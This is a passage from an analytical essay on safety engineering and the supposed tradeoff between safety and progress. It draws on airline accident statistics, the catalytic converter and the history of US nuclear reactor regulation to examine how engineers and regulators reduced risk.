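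The history of electric light is more complicated than the example suggests. Crawford later explained, in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, that electricity at first made fires more common. Insurers lost heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some people suspected arson. By the early 1890s, insurers had traced the losses to exposed wiring and badly made appliances. They then sponsored Underwriters Laboratories, whose staff bent, stretched and soaked electrical wire to see whether it would leak current. A toaster that its maker planned to sell for ten cents was in flames within six minutes of testing. Buyers would pay noticeably more for goods with the laboratory's label, so manufacturers had a reason to pay for testing. The light bulb therefore did not deliver its full safety benefit until people had spent years, and some money, on wiring and standards.

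Crawford calls his attitude solutionism. A solutionist accepts that a new technology causes real harm, looks for the harm early, and works to remove it without giving up the technology. The remedy can be a device, a law or a training course. He says in *A conversation about progress and safety*, published by The Roots of Progress, that people achieve safety through "applied intelligence", the same way they got food and shelter.

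Crawford also makes the stronger claim that "there is no such tradeoff" between safety and progress, because safety is part of progress. This is true only because of how he defines progress. A drug company that counts safety as part of progress still has to decide how many months to test a drug while patients wait. Crawford accepts this later in the same chapter, where he says that speed trades off against safety because untested drugs would reach the market faster. He ends up hoping for "wise tradeoffs", which is close to what Kaplan and Garrick wanted, but he adds the expectation that people who look for a better design will usually find one.

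### How engineers take risk out

The most reliable method is to remove the hazard, as the potters did when they stopped using raw lead. But the hazard is often what makes the technology useful. An airliner, for example, has to fly high and fast with a lot of fuel on board.

Engineers can also leave a safety margin by making a part stronger than it should need to be. Suppose the load on a crane's cable averages 10 tonnes and the strength of such cables averages 15 tonnes, each with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. If both follow a bell curve, the load will exceed the strength about 1 time in 5,000. If the average strength is 17 tonnes, this falls to about 1 time in 2.7 million. The cable is only 13% stronger, but it is more than 500 times less likely to break. In practice the gain is less certain, because nobody has measured how loads behave that far from the average, and a driver who hears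 about the stronger cable may start lifting heavier loads. A margin also costs money. On an aircraft, for example, stronger parts usually weigh more, so the airline spends more on fuel.

Redundancy means fitting a spare. A twin-engined airliner can climb and land on one engine, so a single engine failure should not bring it down.

Defence in depth uses a series of barriers, usually of different kinds. To keep a plane from hitting a mountain, an airline gives the crew a display that shows where they are, an alarm that sounds if they get too close to the ground, and training in how to respond to it. Each is a backup in case the one before it fails. Road safety has improved through a similar mix of seat belts, divided highways, driving tests and campaigns against drunk driving. Crawford puts the death rate per motor vehicle in 1913 at about twenty times today's.

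A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when it breaks down. In a train's automatic air brake, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. An airliner has no comparable safe state until it has landed. Shutting down a reactor makes it only partly safe because its fuel keeps producing decay heat, so some designers want cooling that needs no pumps.

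Finally, engineers can learn from incidents, including those that hurt nobody. If three independent barriers each fail 1 time in 100, near misses in which two fail and the third holds are about 300 times as common as accidents in which all three fail. An airline that hears about those near misses can fix the barriers before anyone dies.

*Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), published by the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, describes how this works. Since the late 1990s the agency has let pilots, mechanics and others report their own honest mistakes without punishment. In 2017 a crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway. They had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and other crews could have made the same error. Pilots' reports also showed that the alarm for nearby terrain sometimes sounded when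 there was no danger, so crews were starting to ignore it. Analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and reports of them fell. Without the pilots' reports, airlines would have kept relying on the alarm while crews gradually stopped responding to it.

### Why the barriers have to fail separately

Three barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 will all fail together only 1 time in 1,000,000 if the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely. That condition doesn't hold in a common-cause failure, where a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards. For example, a fire may burn through the cables to three pumps that share a room, or a mechanic may make the same mistake on all three. A flood may also disable all three if the designer underestimated how high the water could reach.

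In a simple model, 5% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three barriers. The chance of such an event is 5% of 1 in 100, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that all three fail for separate reasons is less than 1 in 1,000,000, so the total chance that all three fail is still about 1 in 2,000.

| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are common-cause |
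|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

With the shared cause, the risk with three barriers is about 500 times what the owner expected. The third barrier cuts the risk by only 15%, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Keeping three barriers and reducing the common-cause share from 5% to 1% would help much more, lowering the risk to about 1 in 10,000. That might mean buying pumps from different makers, putting them in different rooms, and never letting one mechanic service them all on the same day. Full independence is hard to achieve, though, and if even 1 failure in 10,000 has a shared cause, the risk is double what it would be with fully independent barriers.

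Common causes also make it harder to learn from near misses. In the 5% example, all three barriers fail together nearly twice as often as exactly two do, so an operator could have almost no near misses to investigate before an accident.

The worst airline accident of 2025 may be a case of this kind. An Air India Boeing 787 lost thrust just after take-off from Ahmedabad and crashed, killing 260 people. Since a 787 can climb on one of its two engines, something probably affected both. The investigation was still under way in 2026, according to Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety nonprofit.

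So safeguards can reduce risk enormously at modest cost only if they fail independently. An owner needs to know how often the safeguards fail together as well as how many there are, and the rate of joint failure is much harder to measure.

### Fifty years of safer flying

Airlines have used all of these methods, and their record is the best evidence for the engineering view. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management at MIT, measures a passenger's risk of dying on a flight as the number of passengers killed, including in deliberate attacks, divided by the number who boarded. The worldwide figures come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

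| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year. It fell even faster before the start of Barnett's series. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing figures for commercial jets of more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five in 1969. There were so few jets in 1959 that a few crashes could make the rate very high, so 1969 is the fairer starting point.

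ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents on scheduled flights had fallen from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, mostly because of the Air India crash. The 2025 toll works out to 78 deaths per billion passengers, or about 1 in 12.8 million, close to Barnett's last figure. At the 1968–1977 rate, about 14,000 of the nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025 would have died.

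Progress may have slowed recently. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts accidents differently and found eight fatal ones in 2025. Its five-year average fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA also calculates a "fatality risk", which counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half an accident. According to its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this measure fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was 0.12 again in 2025. One or two crashes can change this average substantially, so it is too early to say that the improvement has stopped.

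Meanwhile, the number of jet flights rose from 1.8 million in 1965 to 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026).

Flying also became cheaper, at least in the United States. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Is air travel becoming pricier for travelers?* (2023) estimates that the average American had to work about 30 hours to pay for a round trip in 1979 and 17 hours in 2016. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *2025 Annual Average Domestic Air Fare Decreases from 2024* (2026) reports an average domestic fare of $387 in 2025, 37.3% below the 1995 level after inflation. Those fares leave out optional charges such as baggage fees, which have grown, so the actual saving is smaller.

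Richards (2007), in *Did Passenger Fare Savings Occur After Airline Deregulation?*, shows that the average price per passenger-mile on American airlines had been falling in real terms since the middle or late 1960s, and that the trend did not change markedly with deregulation in 1978, which people often credit for the lower fares. The fall in price therefore overlaps with almost all of Barnett's series.

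If a single setting had traded safety against benefit, a 39-fold cut in risk should have made flights fewer or more expensive. Instead, flights became cheaper and more numerous. Fares might have fallen further without the safety improvements, but the outcome shows that, over fifty years, improving the available combinations of safety and benefit mattered far more than choosing among them.

### Which changes did the work

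Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The figures below are the last in each series, from about 1981 for the first generation and about 2008 for the second.

| Generation | First in service | Typical technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 |
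| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain alarms | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

The case for engineering is more persuasive when a particular fix matches a fall in a particular kind of crash than when only the total falls. Terrain alarms and navigation displays help prevent crashes in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground because they don't know where they are. These crashes were 87% less frequent in the third generation of aircraft than in the second. With fly-by-wire, a computer carries the pilot's commands to the wings and tail and can block any that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits. Accidents in which the crew lost control in flight were 91% less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third.

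Airbus has an interest in this conclusion, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus also leaves the Air India crash out of its statistics because investigators have not yet classified the cause. The comparison is not entirely fair to older designs, because the newest aircraft tend to belong to richer airlines, which can afford better training and maintenance.

Differences between countries suggest that those other things matter a great deal. Barnett divides countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, passengers in the worst group died at 36.5 times the rate of those in the best, though airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Some of the gap reflects older and smaller aircraft, but much of it probably comes from training, maintenance, airports and government oversight. MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever*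 reports that, in Barnett's previous analysis, the highest-risk countries were about as dangerous as the safest ones had been 40 or 50 years earlier. The knowledge that would make them safer already exists, so they are well inside the frontier described in the first section.

Learning from accidents is uneven too. International rules require governments to investigate accidents and publish their findings. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, IATA found that investigators had completed 63% of reports worldwide as the rules require, but only 19% in Africa, which also has the highest regional accident rate.

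American aviation provides a partial test of how much organised learning can reduce risk. A White House commission set up in 1996, during a crisis over airline safety, called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Government and industry then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and incident reports and agree on remedies, which airlines adopted voluntarily. The team's members have adopted more than 100. The FAA reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The agency helped run the programme, so it is judging its own work, and it attributes part of the fall to new aircraft and regulations.

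Barnett does not try to separate the contributions of hardware, training and oversight, and nobody else has done so cleanly. On the available evidence, better aircraft account for a large part of the improvement, but a country that bought them without the training and inspection would gain much less safety.

### Smog and the catalytic converter

People trying to clean up car exhaust in the United States first tried to trade safety against progress, then found a way to avoid the trade-off. Los Angeles had serious smog by the 1940s. Crawford describes a device that Eugene Houdry, an engineer known for his work in oil refining, demonstrated in 1954. The device passed exhaust gases over a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up, and turned unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water.

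Carmakers did little with the idea until clean-air laws in the 1960s required drastic cuts in pollution. They first adjusted the engine. Changing the spark timing reduced emissions but increased fuel use, the kind of tradeoff the dial describes. General Motors also built two steam cars, which were cleaner and quieter but heavy, expensive and slow to warm up, and they got less than about 10 miles per gallon.

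None of this was enough to meet the limits due in 1975, but the catalytic converter met them without interfering with the engine. It became standard on new American cars that year, and a version that also reduced nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76% below 1960s levels, and those of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were down 96%, while people kept driving more each decade.

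Making the converter created risks of its own. It needs platinum and similar metals, and producing enough for one car meant mining about a ton of rock. One South African company hired 10,000 more miners to supply General Motors alone. Mining is dangerous, so a full account would subtract the harm to those miners from the benefit to people in Los Angeles. The benefit would very likely still be much larger than the harm.

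Strict regulation helped here by setting a limit that no existing car could meet at an acceptable price. The industry's engineers then found a way to meet it. A regulator who demands more safety can therefore prompt engineers to find ways of achieving it with less sacrifice. But the catalysts might not have worked, and Americans would then have faced the choice between dirtier air and worse cars that the early engine adjustments implied.

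### Slow, costly and chosen with hindsight

Most of this safety came late. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, Crawford concedes that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place". For example, in 1902 American researchers tested food preservatives by feeding them to twelve young men, and in 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress required safety tests for drugs the following year, but government scientists needed two more decades to work out how many animals to use, of which species and for how long. As with Plant A, someone has to decide whether people may use the existing version in the meantime.

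Crawford replies that engineers now look for dangers earlier. In the 1970s, before anyone had been harmed, biologists voluntarily paused some genetic experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on safety procedures. Companies tested self-driving cars extensively before wide use, and he cites a study that found 92% fewer injuries with Waymo's cars than with human drivers. These are good examples, but Waymo's engineers could learn from a century of car crashes. Nobody could tell how much danger the Asilomar precautions had averted.

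Airlines also had an unusual advantage in learning from failures. With tens of millions of flights a year, even a very safe industry has a few fatal accidents and many more incidents to study. By contrast, a fleet of 400 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, would average one accident every 25 years. Its engineers would have to learn almost entirely from smaller failures.

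Safety engineering is also expensive, and the argument for it does not rule out bad safety measures. Airlines pay for simulators, inspections and spare equipment, and some of the money they and their passengers spend on safety is probably wasted. Crawford himself thinks airport security screening is far more trouble than it is worth. He points out that if airport delays lead people to drive instead, the extra road deaths are much less visible than a plane crash.

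The strongest objection to the argument is that its examples are mostly technologies that succeeded. Airliners and electric wiring are still in use because they became safe enough, so anyone who looks for examples among today's technologies will mostly find successes. Doctors once treated syphilis with mercury, which nearly killed the patients. Nobody made mercury safe, and better drugs replaced it. Hydrogen-filled passenger airships disappeared after a series of fires and crashes. Motorcycles are still in use but remain far less safe than cars. A fair test would list the dangerous technologies of, say, 1920 and follow all of them, but Crawford's histories start from the ones that succeeded. They show that large reductions in risk have happened in very different fields, but they can't show how likely the next technology is to achieve one.

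### Near zero for whom

The record strongly supports the weaker claim for engineering, that redesign can often cut risk greatly without reducing the benefit. Flying became dozens of times safer as it grew cheaper and more common, and cars became much cleaner while remaining useful.

The stronger claim, that engineers can bring a risk so near to zero that nobody needs to weigh it, holds for nearly all airline passengers but not for regulators and manufacturers. At 78 deaths per billion passengers and $14.2 million per death, avoiding the danger on an average flight is worth about $1.10 to each passenger. In the two safer of Barnett's three groups of countries, where the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million, it is worth 18 cents. Hardly any passenger should consider it when choosing a $387 ticket. But $1.10 for each of 5 billion passengers comes to about $5.5 billion a year. Using an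 American value for the whole world is crude, but on any reasonable figure, regulators and manufacturers still have a lot of harm to weigh against the cost of preventing it.

Even the airline passenger's near-zero risk took more than half a century to reach, and the estimate comes from a long record of actual flights and deaths. That record is possible because an airline crash kills at most several hundred people. ICAO identifies rare catastrophes as the part of the problem airlines have not solved, and a single crash caused two-thirds of the deaths in 2025. Where even one accident would do too much harm to be accepted as a way of learning, engineers have to argue that the risk is near zero before they have a record to prove it.

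## How reactor safety was decided in the United States, 1954 to 1990

When Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954, nobody had run a commercial one, so American regulators had to judge safety without an operating record. By 1990 the country had 112 commercial reactors. Regulators had tried to limit the danger by keeping reactors away from cities, enclosing them in concrete, making their designers plan for imagined accidents, restricting how hot the fuel could get, and setting numerical goals. These measures are so different that it is hard to describe them as a steady increase in strictness.

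The main history is *Safe Enough?* (2021) by Thomas Wellock, the NRC's official historian. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) covers many of the same events more briefly. The NRC published the shorter book, but Walker and Wellock often criticize the agency's predecessor.

### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers, while the agency continued to make nuclear weapons. The country did not immediately need the electricity, but officials were in a hurry because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". According to Walker and Wellock, the commissioners took safety seriously because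 one bad accident could destroy the industry, but they more readily assumed that someone would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build the reactors.

In 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder, an advanced reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the staff was still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then granted a permit by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the open questions before it ran the reactor. This angered members of Congress, and in 1957 Congress changed the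 law to make the panel's reports public and require a public hearing on every reactor.

The same law dealt with insurance. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government covered more. Congress added $500 million, a figure one senator had picked rather arbitrarily. So companies were unwilling to build if they might have to pay for a disaster, even when they thought one very unlikely.

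By the early 1970s critics were saying that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974. The NRC, which opened in January 1975, took over regulation, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. The NRC has said it has "only one mission", to make sure that civilian nuclear power is used with adequate protection for the public and the environment.

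This removed one bias but may have introduced another. Josiah Neeley, an energy policy analyst quoted in The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, complains that the NRC would not see it as a failure if no new plant ever opened. He has a point about incentives, since people blame the NRC for a reactor accident but not for the smoke from a coal plant built instead. Still, the NRC did not act as if it wanted no reactors, since it granted more than 40 full-power licences in the nine years after August 1980.

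### Distance, then concrete

Distance was the first protection. In 1950 an advisory committee to the AEC suggested a rule of thumb for the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

A small reactor that produces 10 megawatts of heat would need empty land for one mile around it. A large modern one, which produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need about 17 miles, or some 940 square miles of land. Risk here is close to a single dial, because on a given site more power means more danger to the neighbours.

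A containment building could replace some of the empty land around a reactor. Owners had to buy that land themselves, so they pressed manufacturers to design safeguards that would let them buy less of it, according to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an account of the early reactor market. These "engineered safeguards" included the containment building, sprays, filters and emergency cooling pumps. In the 1960s the AEC still informally refused sites inside cities, such as one that a utility wanted in the middle of New York, but it accepted suburban sites.

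If the safeguards work, a reactor can produce the same electricity on less land without endangering anyone more, but a failure would endanger more people because more would live nearby. American regulators still prefer thinly populated areas. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that follows a presidential order of May 2025, would allow reactors in more crowded areas when a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justifies it.

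### The worst accident anyone thought credible

To decide how strong reactor safeguards should be, the AEC needed to know what they had to withstand. It had no accident data, so its experts analyzed hypothetical accidents. WASH-740, a 1957 study, estimated that if half of a reactor's core escaped into the air, with no containment and the wind blowing toward a city, the accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. Wellock likens this to judging air travel by imagining a crash into Yankee Stadium during the World Series. When the AEC updated the study in 1965 for the larger reactors then under construction, the estimated death toll rose to 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update because it had no defensible probability to publish with that number.

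For licensing, the staff used a less extreme test. They chose the worst accidents they considered credible, called design-basis accidents, and an applicant had to show by calculation that the plant could withstand each one without harming the public. The owner had to provide for every accident on the list and could largely ignore any that the experts had judged incredible, so a great deal depended on the experts' judgement of what was credible. The chairman of the AEC's expert panel told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

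Regulators can make such a list stricter by adding accidents or by assuming that each one is more severe. Either change requires specific equipment, which may not protect against other dangers. A plant can therefore be very well protected against everything on the list but poorly protected against a danger that was left off.

### A pipe that breaks in an instant

The accident that came to dominate reactor design starts with a break in the largest pipe in the cooling system. Designers must assume that the pipe snaps completely and instantly and that the ends move apart, so water pours out of both. Engineers call this a double-ended guillotine break. Designers must also assume that the plant loses outside power and that the most important single pump, generator or other active part fails. The cooling water is hot and under high pressure, so much of it turns to steam as it escapes. The containment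 building has to withstand the surge in pressure, and emergency pumps have to cover the core with water again before decay heat ruins the fuel.

Experts at the time considered such a break unlikely or practically impossible. The AEC assumed one anyway because nobody could say how often pipes of any size would break. If a plant could cope with the largest possible leak, it should also cope with smaller ones. A fixed assumption also meant that the applicant and the reviewer did the same calculation and didn't have to argue at every plant about how large a leak to assume.

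Ted Rockwell, an engineer who had helped to run the US Navy's reactor programme, was among those who called the break impossible. The largest pipes are about three feet across, with steel walls about four inches thick. The steel is ductile, which means it stretches before it tears, so a cracked pipe should leak well before it breaks. Even a pipe that does fail takes some time to separate, and its supports keep the ends from moving freely.

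The operating record supports these engineers but can't prove them right. In about 2,500 reactor-years of American operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), coolant losses came from stuck valves and leaking pump seals rather than from breaks in large pipes. But even if a large pipe broke once every 1,000 reactor-years on average, there would be about a 1-in-12 chance of seeing no break in 2,500. The stronger evidence is what engineers know about steel. In 2004 an NRC official told a public meeting that experts had come to consider these breaks "very low probability". The NRC was then working on a voluntary rule that would have let owners plan for a smaller break, but it later abandoned the rule. *Reassessing Double-Ended Guillotine Break Requirements* (Weaver, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) revisits the question after five decades of reactor operation.

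A 2002 discovery at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is also a reason for caution. Workers found that leaking, corrosive water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through five inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a liner three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The damage was to the lid rather than a pipe, and the liner held, but a large hole had nearly opened in a way that few people had expected.

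Rockwell was probably right about the pipe. Some of the money owners spent preparing for the break was still useful, because big pumps and a strong building also help with leaks that can happen. A more serious objection than the cost is that the imaginary break took up attention that regulators and designers could have given to smaller, more likely failures.

### When the building was no longer enough

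In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to start a market, and it succeeded, with utilities ordering 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Of the 38 reactors larger than Oyster Creek that the Atomic Energy Commission approved for construction by 1969, 28 were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, although operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its caseload grew by about 600%.

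As reactors grew larger, the case for relying on containment weakened. A larger core gives off more decay heat after shutdown, and the manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. The AEC's experts were confident that a small reactor's building would hold even if the whole core melted, but they feared that molten fuel in a large reactor might burn through the vessel and then the concrete floor, or set off a steam explosion. A task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert, reported in October 1967 that a core melt was improbable but that, if emergency cooling failed, the containment building might fail too.

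The two barriers were therefore not independent. If a melted core always broke through the building, the building would give no extra protection in this accident. From 1967 on, the safety of large reactors depended heavily on whether the emergency cooling worked.

Nobody had shown that it did. According to Idaho National Laboratory, no safety test anywhere had covered a loss of coolant in a large reactor. The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but the project ran late, partly because the AEC moved money from it to the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on a model core nine inches long. They heated it electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the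 core.

A real core is twelve feet long, and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways too, so the tests did not show that real emergency cooling would fail. But the researchers had not expected the result, and that cast doubt on the calculations the AEC relied on for full-sized plants. The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld them even from its oversight committee in Congress. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. Some owners would have to run their plants at lower power, so this was a dial in the narrowest sense, trading power output for safety. Ralph Nader later attacked the criteria as inadequate.

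The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of the AEC's own experts disagreed about the criteria. The final rule made a few small but important changes. Indian Point 1, an older reactor near New York, closed because its owner could hardly have made the modifications it needed. The AEC insisted that its critics had exaggerated the problem. Walker and Wellock think that the AEC's haste to avoid public alarm and licensing delays made the critics' accusations more believable.

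### What Three Mile Island changed

The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 began when maintenance workers accidentally shut down some pumps, a fairly routine mishap. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system, then stuck open, letting cooling water drain out. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a misleading indicator in the control room. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

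The containment building, which designers had sized for an enormous pipe break, held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor (the curie is a unit of radioactivity), fewer than 20 escaped. Studies of the area over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. A stuck valve still ruined the plant. Valves of this type had stuck at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the operators. Airlines later avoided some accidents by sharing this kind of report.

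The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It set stricter requirements for training and licensing operators, encouraged simulator use, and required owners to review the layout of their control rooms. It placed at least two of its inspectors at every site, set up an office to study operating records, and funded research on small leaks. Few of these measures were about making pipes or buildings stronger.

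These changes did not end such failures. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Wellock's book, describes one in 1985 at Davis-Besse, whose reactor was nearly identical to those at Three Mile Island. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within about twenty minutes, and a relief valve again stuck open. Two operators ran down several flights of stairs, unlocked the pump rooms and reset the pumps by hand.

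After Three Mile Island the NRC also required every owner to plan for an evacuation within ten miles of the plant. This brought distance back as a safeguard, but the plans needed help from state and local governments, and the NRC could not compel them to give it. New York's officials said nobody could evacuate Long Island and refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant there. The NRC had given Shoreham a low-power licence, but its owner eventually agreed with the state never to operate it. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule that assumed officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. Seabrook got its licence in 1990, seventeen years after its owners applied to build it.

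### Numbers for "safe enough"

None of these measures answered the question of how much risk was acceptable overall. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, an NRC staff paper, explains that the agency took up the question because of recommendations by the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. The NRC adopted two numerical objectives in 1986:

| Who is at risk | Kind of death | Limit on the added risk |
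|---|---|---|
| An average person within about a mile of the plant | Prompt death from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents |
| People within about ten miles | Cancer caused by the plant's operation | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes |

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The limits were therefore about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer death. The first is stricter, and the second looser, than the level of 1 in 1 million a year below which Britain's Health and Safety Executive usually asks for no further reduction in risk.

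Checking the goals directly means predicting where the radioactive material would go and who would breathe it, so in practice the NRC has used a simpler test. It estimates how often a plant would have an accident in which the fuel overheats and is damaged, a rate called the core damage frequency. If the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the NRC considers the plant likely to meet the goals. If all 112 reactors had been exactly at that limit, the country could have expected one such accident about every 90 years.

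A draft of the policy gives the NRC's preliminary views on acceptable risk and "safety-cost tradeoffs". The policy is the closest thing in this history to an announced setting for a risk dial. But plant owners were not legally required to meet its goals. The NRC used them mainly to decide when to stop asking for improvements at plants that were already safe enough.

### Protection whatever it costs

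Such an improvement is called a backfit, a new safety requirement that regulators impose on a plant they have already licensed, whether it is running or still under construction. A 1970 rule let the AEC order a backfit if it would give substantial additional protection that public safety required. By the end of the decade almost everyone disliked the rule. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that it had not led regulators to consider systematically what older plants needed. Others complained that the staff demanded changes without asking what they cost or whether they helped.

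There is good evidence for the second complaint. By 1976 regulators had required 64 backfits at one reactor. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that separate units of the NRC's staff raised concerns that owners felt they had to address to get a licence, though the agency had not analysed costs and benefits in detail. The NRC itself found that such changes had not always made plants safer. The head of its task force on regulatory reform wrote in 1985 that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have reduced safety.

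The NRC responded that year with a rule that allowed a backfit only if it would substantially increase safety and the gain justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group long critical of the nuclear industry, sued, arguing that the law forbade the NRC to consider cost in any backfit decision. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument but threw out the rule because it could have let cost influence the basic standard of safety.

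The court found two tiers in the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and it may not consider cost when it defines or enforces that standard. Adequate protection allows some risk, so further improvements are usually possible. The NRC may choose to require those too, and it may weigh their costs against their benefits when it decides.

An invented example shows how the tier can determine whether an old plant must add a safety feature. Suppose the feature would halve a plant's yearly accident risk, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, and an accident would cost $100 billion. The feature would then avoid $5 million of expected harm a year. It costs $50 million in a new plant but $300 million in an old one, where workers must tear out finished concrete. Ignoring interest, it would avoid $200 million of expected harm over a new plant's forty years, which is more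 than it costs, but only $100 million over an old plant's last twenty years, a third of its cost there. The NRC can therefore require the feature only in new plants. But if the NRC decides that an old plant lacks adequate protection without it, the owner must spend the $300 million or close the plant.

One of the judges, Stephen Williams, used a similar case to explain why a ban on considering cost would be perverse. Under such a ban, the NRC would have to require the feature at every plant or at none. He added that owners might not voluntarily buy even worthwhile safety devices, because bankruptcy and legal limits on liability protect them from the full cost of an accident. But he declined to join the court in saying that cost can never affect what is adequate. If energy were very scarce, he wrote, an expensive safety measure could cause more deaths through economic hardship than it prevented.

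The court drew on a 1973 decision in which the AEC said that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". Under this rule, as under HSE's ceiling in Britain, a greater need for electricity does not justify a greater risk, at least until the public has adequate protection.

The NRC rewrote its rule in 1988 to follow the ruling, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). The Union of Concerned Scientists had wanted the rule to include objective criteria for telling the two tiers apart, but it did not get them. This is a weakness, because an official can call a measure an optional extra if it seems too expensive, or call it necessary for adequate protection to avoid a cost-benefit analysis.

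### How well one dial fits

Regulators had several controls, and tightening each one had a different price:

| Control | What regulators could change | What tightening it mainly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Size of the empty zone, nearness of cities | Land and choice of site |
| Containment | Pressure the building must withstand | Concrete and steel |
| Design-basis accidents | Which accidents to plan for, and how severe | Extra equipment and analysis |
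| Emergency-cooling rule | Permitted fuel temperature | Equipment and, at some plants, electricity |
| Operators and evacuation | Training, staffing, emergency plans | Wages, time and the cooperation of local governments |
| Safety goals | Acceptable estimated risk | Studies and further improvements |

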